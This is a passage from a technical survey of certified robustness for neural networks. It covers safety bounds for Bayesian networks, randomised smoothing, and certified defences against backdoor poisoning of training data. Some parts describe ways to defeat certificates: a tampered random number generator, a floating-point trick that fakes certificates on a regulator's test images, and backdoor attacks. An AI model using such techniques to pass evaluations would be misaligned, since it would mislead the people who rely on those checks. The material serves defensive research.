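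Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply the method of certifying randomly drawn models, using a verifier for ordinary networks. For an estimate within θ of the truth, with probability at most γ of being wrong, the Chernoff bound asks for

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

draws. They set both θ and γ to 0.075, which gives 292. A sequential rule stops sooner when the answer is close to 0 or 1, after at most 171 or 181 draws once the interval for the probability lies below 0.1 or above 0.9.

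An error of 0.075 is fine for comparing models but far too large for a safety guarantee, since the true failure probability could be as high as 7.5% even if the estimate is zero. A direct count gives a tighter bound of about 1.5% at the same confidence, if someone fixes the number of draws at 171 in advance and verifies that all of them are safe.

The verifier limited what Cardelli and colleagues could certify. It handled a network with 512 hidden units that distinguished ones from sevens, with changes allowed in only one small feature of the image. For all ten digits, and for two kinds of German traffic sign, they used gradient attacks instead, so those results aren't certificates. The traffic-sign network had about 4.3 million weights.

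### P_safe and boxes of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, wanted a bound that is true outright, with no confidence level attached. For a set T of allowed inputs and a set S of safe outputs, they define

P_safe(T, S) = Pr[f_w(x) is in S for every x in T],

where w is one draw of the weights from the posterior and f_w is the resulting network. They show that P_safe is at most the lowest per-input probability of safety, which is the earlier inequality between joint and per-input failure turned round. A lower bound on P_safe therefore covers each allowed input as well.

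P_safe equals the posterior probability of the set of all safe weights. That set is far too complicated to describe, so Wicker and colleagues collect pieces of it:

1. Draw weights from the posterior and put a box around them, giving every weight a lowest and a highest value.
2. Pass the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network with interval bound propagation. The product of a weight and an input takes its extreme values at one of four corners, so each layer needs only simple arithmetic.
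3. If every possible output lies in S, keep the box. Every network in it is safe on every allowed input.
4. Repeat, remove overlaps, and add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

The total can't exceed P_safe. A more expensive variant tracks sloping lines instead of intervals and gives slightly tighter results.

They tried this on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 91% test accuracy. For four properties, such as never advising a climb in a stated region, the lower bounds on P_safe ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999. A bound of 0.9999 means at most one posterior draw in 10,000 violates the property anywhere in the region. The calculations took between 26 seconds and 12 minutes.

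On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues certified P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. But for two-layer networks, each pixel could change by only 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, which is too small for an ordinary digital image to record. For networks with one hidden layer, the radius was 0.025, or about six steps. S contained the network's own prediction for the image, whether or not it was correct, so the MNIST results concern the stability of the network's predictions, not their accuracy.

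The radii are small because probabilities multiply across weights. With independent Gaussian weights, a box that reaches 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean holds 98.8% of the probability for one weight, but only about 4 in a million for 1,000 weights. The two-layer network above has roughly 269,000 weights, so a box holding 90% of its posterior has to reach about 5.1 standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight. The certificate must hold even if all the weights take their worst values in that range at once, which no realistic draw does. Only a very narrow posterior can pass. Adding many smaller boxes hardly helps, because each holds a tiny share of the probability.

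### One network or the average of many

Most users of a Bayesian network average the class probabilities over the posterior and choose the class with the highest average, rather than deploying a single network drawn from the posterior. This choice is deterministic. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) call the network decision-robust if the choice stays in the safe set for every allowed input. They call the older property, measured by P_safe, probabilistic robustness.

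Neither implies the other. In the earlier example of three models that each fail on a different input, P_safe is zero. But if every model is always fully confident, the average gives the correct class a probability of 2/3 at each of the three inputs, so every decision is right. Conversely, suppose 90% of draws give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.51 throughout T, and the other 10% give it zero. P_safe is 0.9, but the average is 0.459, so the decision is wrong.

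A stricter safe set links the two. If S requires the correct class to have a probability above a, the average probability of that class is at least a × P_safe. With a = 0.6 and P_safe = 0.97, the average is at least 0.582, which is above 0.5, so the correct class must have the highest average probability.

Wicker and colleagues again cut the weights into boxes to bound the average directly. For each box, they take the lowest probability of the correct class over all weights in the box and all inputs in T, and multiply it by the box's posterior probability. They treat weights outside the boxes as giving the correct class zero probability. The 2023 method also finds boxes in which every network fails, and these give an upper bound on P_safe.

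| Task | Network | Allowed inputs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice | 40 networks, one hidden layer of 125 units each | Whole input space, in 1.8 million boxes | P_safe above 0.98 in 74.0% of boxes, below 0.05 in 20.6% |
| Concrete strength | One hidden layer of 100 units | Typical radius 0.03 | P_safe above 0.7 (below 0.7 at about 0.06) |
| MNIST digits | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.075 per pixel | Decisions robust on average over 1,000 images |
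| Two German traffic signs | Convolutional, 471,000 weights | 2/255 per colour value | Correct decision certified for 53.8% of 250 images |

The aircraft result is the most useful kind, because it covers every situation the system can meet instead of a few test points. The system was 92% accurate, so a good deal of its correct advice wasn't robust. Strong left and strong right turns did worst, with 53.4% and 55.0% of boxes certified safe. (The counts for strong left add up to about 11,000 more than the stated total, so the shares are approximate.)

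A more serious problem is that the boxes described in the paper hold too little probability to support these numbers. For the aircraft networks, Wicker and colleagues state that they used five boxes reaching 2.5 standard deviations each way. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases. By the paper's own formula for a Gaussian posterior, five such boxes together hold less than one millionth of the probability, so they can't prove that P_safe is above 0.98. For the traffic signs, three boxes of three standard deviations in 471,000 dimensions hold less than 10^−500 of the probability.

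Either the program used much wider boxes than the paper states or it calculated their probability differently. Until someone reconciles the settings with the results, the figures for Gaussian posteriors shouldn't go into a safety case. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo calculation avoids the problem because it treats the posterior as a finite list of networks, so each box is a single point with a known probability.

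### Models with random latent variables

Some models, often including image generators, have fixed weights but draw a new random vector z, called a latent variable, for each output. A guarantee that holds for every z is not achievable when z is Gaussian, because z can take any value and extreme values produce meaningless outputs. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) therefore require that, for every input x in the allowed set, the probability over z that the output breaks a stated linear rule is at most ε.

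Their proof first confines z to a large box. Inside it, a standard optimisation technique called Lagrangian duality gives a function of z that is linear and at least as large as the true violation. Failures can then only occur beyond a flat boundary. Let r be the distance of that boundary from the average z, in standard deviations. The result is the half-space formula again, plus a correction:

failure probability ≤ Φ(−r) + Pr[z falls outside the box].

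The duality argument proves that all failures lie behind a flat surface, a proof that was missing from the noise calculations for image classifiers. The argument holds for any choice of its internal multipliers, so a program can adjust them by gradient descent to make the bound as low as possible.

The right-hand side also bounds the joint failure probability, which is a stronger result than Dvijotham and colleagues ask for. The flat boundary is the same for every x in the allowed set, so any z inside the box and on the boundary's safe side is safe for all those inputs.

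In the experiment, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a neural process, a network that imitates a Gaussian process, on cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1 and never fall. The network had three hidden layers of 64 units. For input intervals of width 0.02, they calculated limits that hold for the output with probability at least 99%. The limits generally rose from left to right, as they should. This small demonstration used one-dimensional curves and didn't test an adversary who can change many inputs.

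*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to networks with randomness in every layer, including Bayesian and dropout networks. Ordinary duality adds a linear penalty when the values in one layer don't match what the previous layer would produce. In the extended version, the penalty can be any function of those values. The problem then splits into one maximisation per layer, and every choice of penalty functions gives a valid bound. For properties that are averages, the best choice gives the exact answer, though finding that choice is intractable in general.

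Berrada and colleagues' classification bound applies to the average class probability, so it concerns decision robustness and not P_safe. They raised the certified robust accuracy of a Bayesian network on MNIST from 60.2% to 74.6%. The networks had not been trained to make verification easier.

They also certified how well a dropout network separates familiar images from foreign ones under attack. The proved minimum score rose from 0% to 29%, which is a real improvement in the method, but the guarantee is still below the 50% that random guessing gets.

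The theorem requires every layer's output to stay within fixed limits, but Gaussian weights violate this requirement. One can cut off the tails of the Gaussian, but then the bound must include the discarded probability, as in Dvijotham and colleagues' formula.

### When the posterior has to be right

The probabilities in all these guarantees come from the model's own posterior, which may be a poor approximation or rest on a bad prior. Whether this undermines the guarantees depends on what is actually random.

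If a company releases a network by drawing its weights from a fitted Gaussian, then P_safe, calculated for that Gaussian, is the true probability that the released network is safe on T. The Gaussian need not resemble the exact posterior, because the weights are drawn from the Gaussian itself. This interpretation requires only that the calculation is correct and the draw is truly random.

When nothing is sampled and the posterior expresses uncertainty about one unknown function, such as how the strength of concrete varies with its ingredients, P_safe is a degree of belief. It matches the frequency of harm only if the prior, the noise model and the approximation are all good enough. Errors can also build up if a controller feeds one prediction into the next.

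Small errors in the distribution of each weight can add up to a large error in the approximate posterior. Replacing one distribution with another changes the probability of an event by at most the total variation distance between them, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a Gaussian posterior over 1,000 independent weights is approximated with the right means but standard deviations 10% too small, this distance is at least 0.89. In principle, an event with a probability of 1% under the approximation could then be likely under the true posterior. The actual change in P_safe may be far smaller, but showing that would require a separate argument about the network's outputs.

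The 2019 experiments by Cardelli and colleagues show that the choice of approximation matters in practice. On the ones and sevens, the estimated probability of robustness changed smoothly with the size of the perturbation under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, but under dropout it fell almost directly from 1 to 0. The three had similar accuracy, so an accuracy test wouldn't have shown the difference. Held-out data can reveal a posterior that is wrong at typical inputs, but P_safe depends on the worst inputs in T, which test sets rarely contain.

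### Are Bayesian networks naturally robust?

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial attacks even without special training. The intuition is that networks sampled from the posterior make similar predictions near the training data and different ones elsewhere. An adversarial image should therefore produce conflicting predictions, which a user can detect, and an attack tuned to one sampled network should fail on others.

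Wicker and colleagues (2023) summarise the evidence in favour. Several groups used Bayesian uncertainty to flag adversarial examples, often very successfully. Bekasov and Murray found that networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tended to resist attacks better than ordinary ones. Carbone and colleagues proved that Bayesian networks are robust to gradient-based attacks under the idealised conditions of unlimited data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training. Wicker and colleagues' aircraft networks also had higher certified bounds when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than with variational inference.

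The theorem covers only gradient attacks. A gradient attack on the average prediction follows the average of the networks' gradients, which can cancel even if each network is easy to fool. The attacker then has no direction to follow, but a failing input may still exist, and another kind of search could find it. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that neither this result nor Bekasov and Murray's shows when a given posterior has no adversarial examples.

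Uncertainty is also a weak defence against attackers who know it is being checked, since they can look for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. In 2018, Cardelli and colleagues found that the ratio of the highest variance near a test image to the variance at the image itself fell quickly as they modelled deeper networks. A smaller ratio would make it harder for a rule that rejects high-variance inputs to detect altered images.

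In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim of natural robustness. They used relatively simple attacks on three tasks: predicting labels from the averaged output, detecting adversarial examples by their uncertainty, and detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. Networks trained with the best approximate methods were highly susceptible, as were those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Feng and colleagues also report conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that made the claim.

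The result for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo matters most, because it makes the vulnerability harder to attribute to a crude approximation of the posterior. It doesn't refute the theorem about infinite networks, since no finite network meets the theorem's conditions. But a successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, so it is stronger evidence than the favourable experiments, which mostly record failed attacks. Natural robustness therefore looks wrong as a general claim about networks people can train.

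The traffic-sign experiment supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. With ordinary Bayesian training, Wicker and colleagues reached 98% accuracy but couldn't certify any of the images they tried. They got certificates only after training specifically for robustness, and accuracy then fell to 72% or 74% (the paper gives both figures) on a task with just two classes.

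## 2018 onwards: adding noise to make a model provably robust

In a Bayesian network, the randomness comes from uncertainty about the weights, and a guarantee can fail because the posterior is wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise of a chosen size to every input. The developer then knows the noise distribution exactly and can prove robustness without analysing the network.

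### Why certificates, and why noise

By 2018 attackers had broken most defences soon after publication. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An attack soon defeated distillation, a defence that trains one network on the outputs of another. Some researchers also argued that adversarial examples would rarely work outside the laboratory, because even slight camera movements rotate and rescale the picture, but attackers then built examples that survive rotation and scaling.

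A certificate covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the certificates of the time worked only on small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact verifiers had not scaled beyond about 100,000 units. No method that analysed a network layer by layer had worked on ImageNet.

Adding noise avoids this limit. If enough noise is added to two nearly identical photographs, the noisy versions have almost the same distribution. Any computation on them, including a network of any size, must then produce almost the same distribution of outputs for both.

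### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a method for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The answers contain random noise, and changing one person's record can change the probability of any set of answers only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised system A then has to satisfy

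Pr[A(x′) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x) is in S] + δ

for every set S of outputs and any two inputs x and x′ within the allowed distance of each other.

Lecuyer and colleagues used this inequality to protect class labels, but S can also be the set of forbidden outputs. If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the system produces a forbidden output on x with probability 0.001, then it does so on any allowed input with probability at most about 0.0027. The bound applies to each input separately, and the probabilities are over the noise that the system adds.

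Computation after the noise cannot weaken the inequality, so the inequality depends only on the noise and the computation before it. If the noise is added after the first layer, that layer needs a known Lipschitz constant L. Otherwise, training would increase the layer's signal until the noise had little effect. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of an existing classifier.

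To choose a label, they averaged each class's score over many noisy runs. The averages obey the same inequality, so the label cannot change if the highest average is greater than e^(2ε) times the second-highest average plus (1 + e^ε)δ. One factor of e^ε allows for the highest average falling, and the other allows for the second-highest rising.

Lecuyer and colleagues built the first certified ImageNet classifier. It certified about 60% of test images at Euclidean distance 0.1, and ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. The distance is small partly because the standard formula requires a lot of noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ has to be 4.8 times the distance covered.

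### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Cohen and colleagues found the largest distance that this kind of argument can certify. They turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, where g(x) is the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x.

Let B be any set of noisy images, such as those that f labels wrongly, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x is in B. An adversary moves x by a distance r to x′. The proof finds the largest possible probability that a noisy copy of x′ is in B.

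1. Compare how likely each noisy image z is under the noise around x′ and under the noise around x. The ratio of the two densities is exp(ru/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), where u is how far z lies from x in the adversary's direction. No other feature of z matters.
2. The worst B has probability p around x and as much as possible around x′, so it should contain the images with the highest ratios. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.
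3. The ratio increases with u, so the worst B is the half-space of all images with u ≥ t, for some threshold t.
4. Around x, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so t = −σΦ⁻¹(p). Around x′ its mean is r, so the probability of B is Φ((r − t)/σ).

Substituting t gives

probability of B at x′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Earlier, converting a certified radius into a failure rate under noise required assuming that the failures lay behind a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the bound holds for a failure region of any shape.

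The certified radius follows directly. Let p_A be the probability of the top class at x. The other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, and the vote cannot change while the bound keeps their total below one half. This holds for every

r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. If p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is larger when several classes share the remaining votes.

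Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that the vote probabilities alone can guarantee. For any longer change, some classifier has the same probabilities at x and a different majority at x′. They note an equivalent result, published by two other groups, that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing is therefore the margin-divided-by-L certificate with a margin of Φ⁻¹(p_A) and L = 1/σ, where the noise determines L regardless of the network.

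### The same theorem as a safety bound

B can be any event, including a forbidden output. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that smoothing certifies the expected value of any bounded function. A failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) is one such function, so a system that adds fresh noise to its input and answers once has an upper bound on its failure probability at every input within distance r.

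| Failure probability at x | At distance σ | At distance 2σ | At distance 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 0.092 | at most 0.37 | at most 0.75 |
| 0.001 | at most 0.018 | at most 0.14 | at most 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | at most 0.00009 | at most 0.003 | at most 0.04 |

An adversary who moves the input by σ can make a one-in-a-thousand failure up to 18 times as likely, and a one-in-a-million failure up to 87 times as likely. To keep the failure probability at or below 0.001 everywhere within σ of x, the probability at x itself must be no more than about 2 in 100,000.

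Lecuyer and colleagues' noise formula gives a weaker bound here. Each application of the inequality covers a distance of only a fraction of σ, so covering σ takes several applications in a row. For a failure probability of 0.001 at x, the best choice of δ gives an upper bound of about 0.07, nearly four times the exact value of 0.018.

The upper bound applies only if the adversary chooses an input before the system draws the noise. If the system reuses a fixed random seed and the adversary knows it, the adversary can search for a change that moves this particular noisy copy into the failure region. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, such a change exists with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), the same expression that is an upper bound on the failure probability for any input chosen before the noise is drawn. With p = 0.001 and r = 2σ, an adversary who knows the noise succeeds at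 least 14% of the time, and possibly almost always.

### ImageNet in 2019 and in 2026

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on noisy images because ordinary training doesn't include images with that much noise. They then tried to certify 500 ImageNet test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

| Euclidean distance | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
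| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could alter one brightness value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 of them by 8 levels each.

These 2019 figures still compare well with those of the best recent networks that have a built-in L. At distance 1, smoothing certified 37% of images in 2019, while the two-billion-parameter network that Hu and colleagues built in 2026 certified 22.4%. Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Hu and colleagues mention the use of diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to remove much of the noise before the classifier runs.

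Their network also needs only one run to produce a certificate, and the certificate holds with certainty. Cohen and colleagues' method took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### Enough samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the input. They use 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to get a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on its probability. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 to that class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ even then takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

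Safety bounds need even more runs. If 100,000 runs at x produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at distance σ is about 0.25%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take around 1.6 billion runs without a failure for a single input.

Hu and colleagues argue that the remaining chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing this chance takes far more noisy copies. The first point is true by definition, but the second seems overstated, because the number of copies grows only logarithmically as the chance shrinks. When every copy agrees, cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies for the same radius. Computation is still an obstacle, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster procedure.

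Everyday predictions take fewer noisy copies of an image than certificates do. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system answered in 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can make the system abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by pushing an image towards a tie. A safety case therefore has to include what happens after the system abstains.

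### Random numbers that someone has altered

The proof requires the noise to be Gaussian and independent. Computers generate this noise using pseudorandom number generators, programs whose output only looks random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed what an attacker can do by tampering with such a generator.

They changed the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time. To turn them into a Gaussian draw, the library uses eight bits to pick a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the rest for a position within the slice. One attack sets the sign bit so that every draw is positive. The noise then only brightens the picture, so the count doesn't measure how the model responds when the picture gets darker.

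Dahiya and colleagues ran the attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Among the images whose predicted class stayed the same, the certified radius was more than 1.5 times too large for 28%, and 81 times too large in the worst case. An overstated radius is dangerous because attacks can succeed beyond the true one. Cohen and colleagues' attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the true radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

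The standard tests for random number generators, from the US standards agency NIST, failed to detect the tampering. Those tests examine streams of bits, whereas smoothing depends on the shape of the resulting bell curve. Averaging the noise would expose the all-positive version, since its mean is 0.8σ instead of zero, but subtler versions need better tests. As evidence that the threat is plausible, Dahiya and colleagues point to the US National Security Agency's backdoor in a generator that the security company RSA adopted as its default.

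### Rounding errors

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a false certificate using a one-line classifier. The classifier takes a brightness value x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal, but a computer rounds after each step and can lose the last digits of x, so the test often fails. If x came from adding noise to a, however, the test nearly always succeeds, so the classifier can detect whether the original brightness was a.

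With σ = 0.5, the classifier returned 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of the input a. A simple, loose confidence bound then certified a radius of 1.26, and the usual Clopper-Pearson limit gives 1.9. The input with brightness zero is 0.82 away, inside both radii, but the classifier returned 1 for 46% of its noisy copies, so the majority vote was different. The smoothing proof relies on two nearby inputs having many of the same noisy copies. In floating-point arithmetic, two slightly different images with thousands of brightness values each can have almost none in common.

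Voráček and Hein extended the trick to a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could add such a component to an ordinary network and have it act only on the regulator's test images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

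For the ordinary classifiers tested, correct certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so accidental errors of this kind may be rare. There is still little reason to accept the risk for images, because the corrected procedure adds almost no computation and needs only a source of fair coin flips. Other certificates also have rounding problems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network that a prominent verifier had checked.

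Voráček and Hein point out that each run of the classifier must also be independent of earlier runs. A program that returns one label for its first million calls and a different label afterwards would pass certification and then fail in use.

### When the distance doesn't match the threat

A Euclidean certificate covers every change up to a certain Euclidean distance, but it doesn't cover larger changes such as a sticker on a stop sign, which alters a few pixels a great deal. The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), exploits this limit by making changes that are large in Euclidean distance but look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour or shading. The altered image gets a wrong label and also a large certified radius. The original image's certificate is still true, because the altered image lies outside its radius.

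Someone who receives only the altered image can't see this. A radius of 1 around it shows that any original within distance 1 would have received the same label, but gives no information about originals further away. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that certificates can create a false sense of security for this reason, and shows how they can help an attacker. An attack that used the certified radius to guide its search found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

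### High-dimensional inputs

Many threat models limit the change to each brightness value instead of the Euclidean distance. The ℓ_q norm covers both cases. It raises the size of each change to the power q, adds the results and takes the q-th root. Setting q = 2 gives Euclidean distance, and as q grows the norm approaches the largest single change.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for ℓ_q norms with q above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of dimensions n grows. The radius is at most a constant times σ/n^(1/2 − 1/q), where the constant depends on the vote probabilities. When a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any one coordinate (q = ∞), the bound is a constant times σ/√n.

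The proof considers an adversary who raises each of the n brightness values by the same small amount a. The sum rises by na, while independent noise moves it by only about σ√n. If the classifier depends only on the sum, its vote flips once a is a modest multiple of σ/√n. Smoothing uses only the vote probabilities, which can't rule out a classifier of this kind.

Gaussian noise achieves this rate simply by dividing its Euclidean radius by n^(1/2 − 1/q). A radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image protects against changes of about 2.3 brightness levels per value. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 protects against changes of about two thirds of a level. Kumar and colleagues show that no symmetric, continuous distribution that acts independently and identically on each value does better, and uniform noise does worse. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing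 of All Shapes and Sizes*, reach the same limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class.

The limit applies to smoothing and doesn't rule out robust networks. De Palma's interval-trained networks certified 35% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8 levels per value. Smoothing would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74 to cover the same changes. A certificate can also get a larger radius by using more information about the network, as *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) discusses.

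High-resolution pictures may also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that noise that obscures a 56 by 56 pixel picture leaves a 224 by 224 version recognisable, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. If σ could grow in proportion to √n, this would cancel the shrinkage. That may work for higher-resolution versions of the same scene, but not for inputs whose extra dimensions carry new information.

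For Euclidean distance, the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) doesn't depend on the dimension n. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on the Euclidean radius that contains a factor of 1/√n and concludes that the radius shrinks as n grows. But the limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n for Gaussian noise. For fixed σ, the factors of √n and 1/√n cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ, so the radius shrinks with dimension only if σ has to shrink.

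Dimension also matters if the developer lets σ vary from input to input, so that easy images get more noise. An adversary who changes the image can then change the noise level too. On a CIFAR-10 image, the length of the noise varies by only about 1.3% from draw to draw, so a 5% change in σ makes two sets of noisy copies almost completely distinguishable. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that, given the same vote probability, such a scheme can never certify a larger radius at an input than constant noise of the same size. Varying σ can still help if the chosen noise level improves the vote. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) continues this line of work.

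### Altered training data

An adversary may also alter the training data. In a backdoor attack, the adversary adds a mark to some training images so that the trained model misclassifies any image with that mark. Smoothing can cover such attacks if we treat the training set and the test image together as the input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to changes in the training labels.

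*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) handles changes to labels, training images and the test image together. The system draws a random subset of the training data, adds noise to it, trains a model and classifies a noisy copy of the test image. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote over the resulting classifications.

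The Neyman-Pearson argument is hard to apply here because the noisy training set is a mixture over an enormous number of subsets. Rose and Oprea instead use f-divergences, building on a method that Dvijotham, Hayes and others published in 2020. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by applying a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of their densities and averaging the result over the original distribution.

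The most useful f-divergence for certificates is the hockey-stick divergence. For a number β of at least 1, it is the largest value, over all sets S, of

Pr[S after the attack] − β × Pr[S before the attack].

With β = e^ε, this is the smallest δ for which the differential-privacy inequality holds, so every β gives a valid bound. In the smoothing example with p = 0.001 and r = σ, the best choice is β = 13.3, which gives δ = 0.0050 and a bound of 0.0133 + 0.0050 = 0.0183. This matches the Neyman-Pearson result. Lecuyer and colleagues' inequality was therefore as strong as Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and their bound was weaker because of the formula they used for the noise.

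The divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts, so bounding it only requires knowing how likely a subset is to contain zero, one, two or more altered examples. Suppose an adversary alters 1% of the training images, each by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, and leaves the labels and the test image alone. Each model trains on 50 random draws from the data, with noise of σ = 0.5 added. If a model trained on clean data would give a forbidden label with probability 0.001, the attack can raise this to at most about 0.11. Without the noise, one has to assume that a single altered image can make the model give the forbidden label, and the bound rises to about 0.40. These probabilities are over the choice of subset and the noise, and the bounds require the adversary to alter the data before either is drawn.

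An upper bound of 0.11 is far too high for a safety guarantee on one model, but a majority vote over many models can still be certified. In classifying ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea kept certified accuracy above 45% when a backdoor attacker could alter 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise to the full training set gave no useful certificate when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the images.

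The noise adds little protection when the adversary can make larger changes. On the full digit task, once the adversary could move each altered image by a distance of 2, the certificates were nearly the same as if the changes were unlimited, so almost all the protection came from the random subsets. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digit tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which would be infeasible for a model that costs millions to train once.

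## 2018 to 2026: guarantees for most inputs instead of every input

An image cannot be certified if even one allowed change to it alters the label. It therefore fails certification whether the network misclassifies one noisy copy in a billion or half of them. Since 2018, some researchers have aimed for a weaker guarantee, that failures are rare among inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

### The case for a small failure probability

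Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a network keeps its label when random noise from a stated distribution is added to the input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) argues that this is the more practical target for systems in benign surroundings. The argument draws on safety engineering, where engineers limit the probability of failure per demand of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown rather than requiring that it never fail, and standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable levels. A similar rate for a network can be estimated by averaging its failure probability over the inputs the system meets in use and allowing for redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, but proof that a failing input exists doesn't provide one.

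Worst-case proofs are also hard to get. On a network that had withstood attacks on 73% of images, De Palma's verifier proved robustness for 1.2%. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) notes that allowing some failures can only increase the radius that a network achieves, so the probabilistic target is never harder to meet.

An adversary doesn't draw inputs from the tested distribution, and an attack can quickly find failures that random noise almost never triggers. Zhao accepts this objection and treats worst-case robustness as a security concern and probabilistic robustness as a safety concern. That division works for a sensor sealed inside a machine but fails for any system that strangers can send inputs to, because a safety guarantee has to account for harm caused by attackers.

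Training for one kind of robustness may do little for the other. Zhao reports that the only earlier method of training for probabilistic robustness, which added randomly perturbed inputs to the training data, gave little or no protection against attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a newer method that deliberately gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples.

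Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Most of its terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality, by which the failure probability is at most the average loss on noisy copies divided by the smallest loss a failure can have. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is at most ½ when the network fails, so a failure's loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Unless failures always have a larger loss than that, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 requires an average loss below about 0.000007. The bound is therefore a poor way to prove that failures are very rare, though it may be useful for training.

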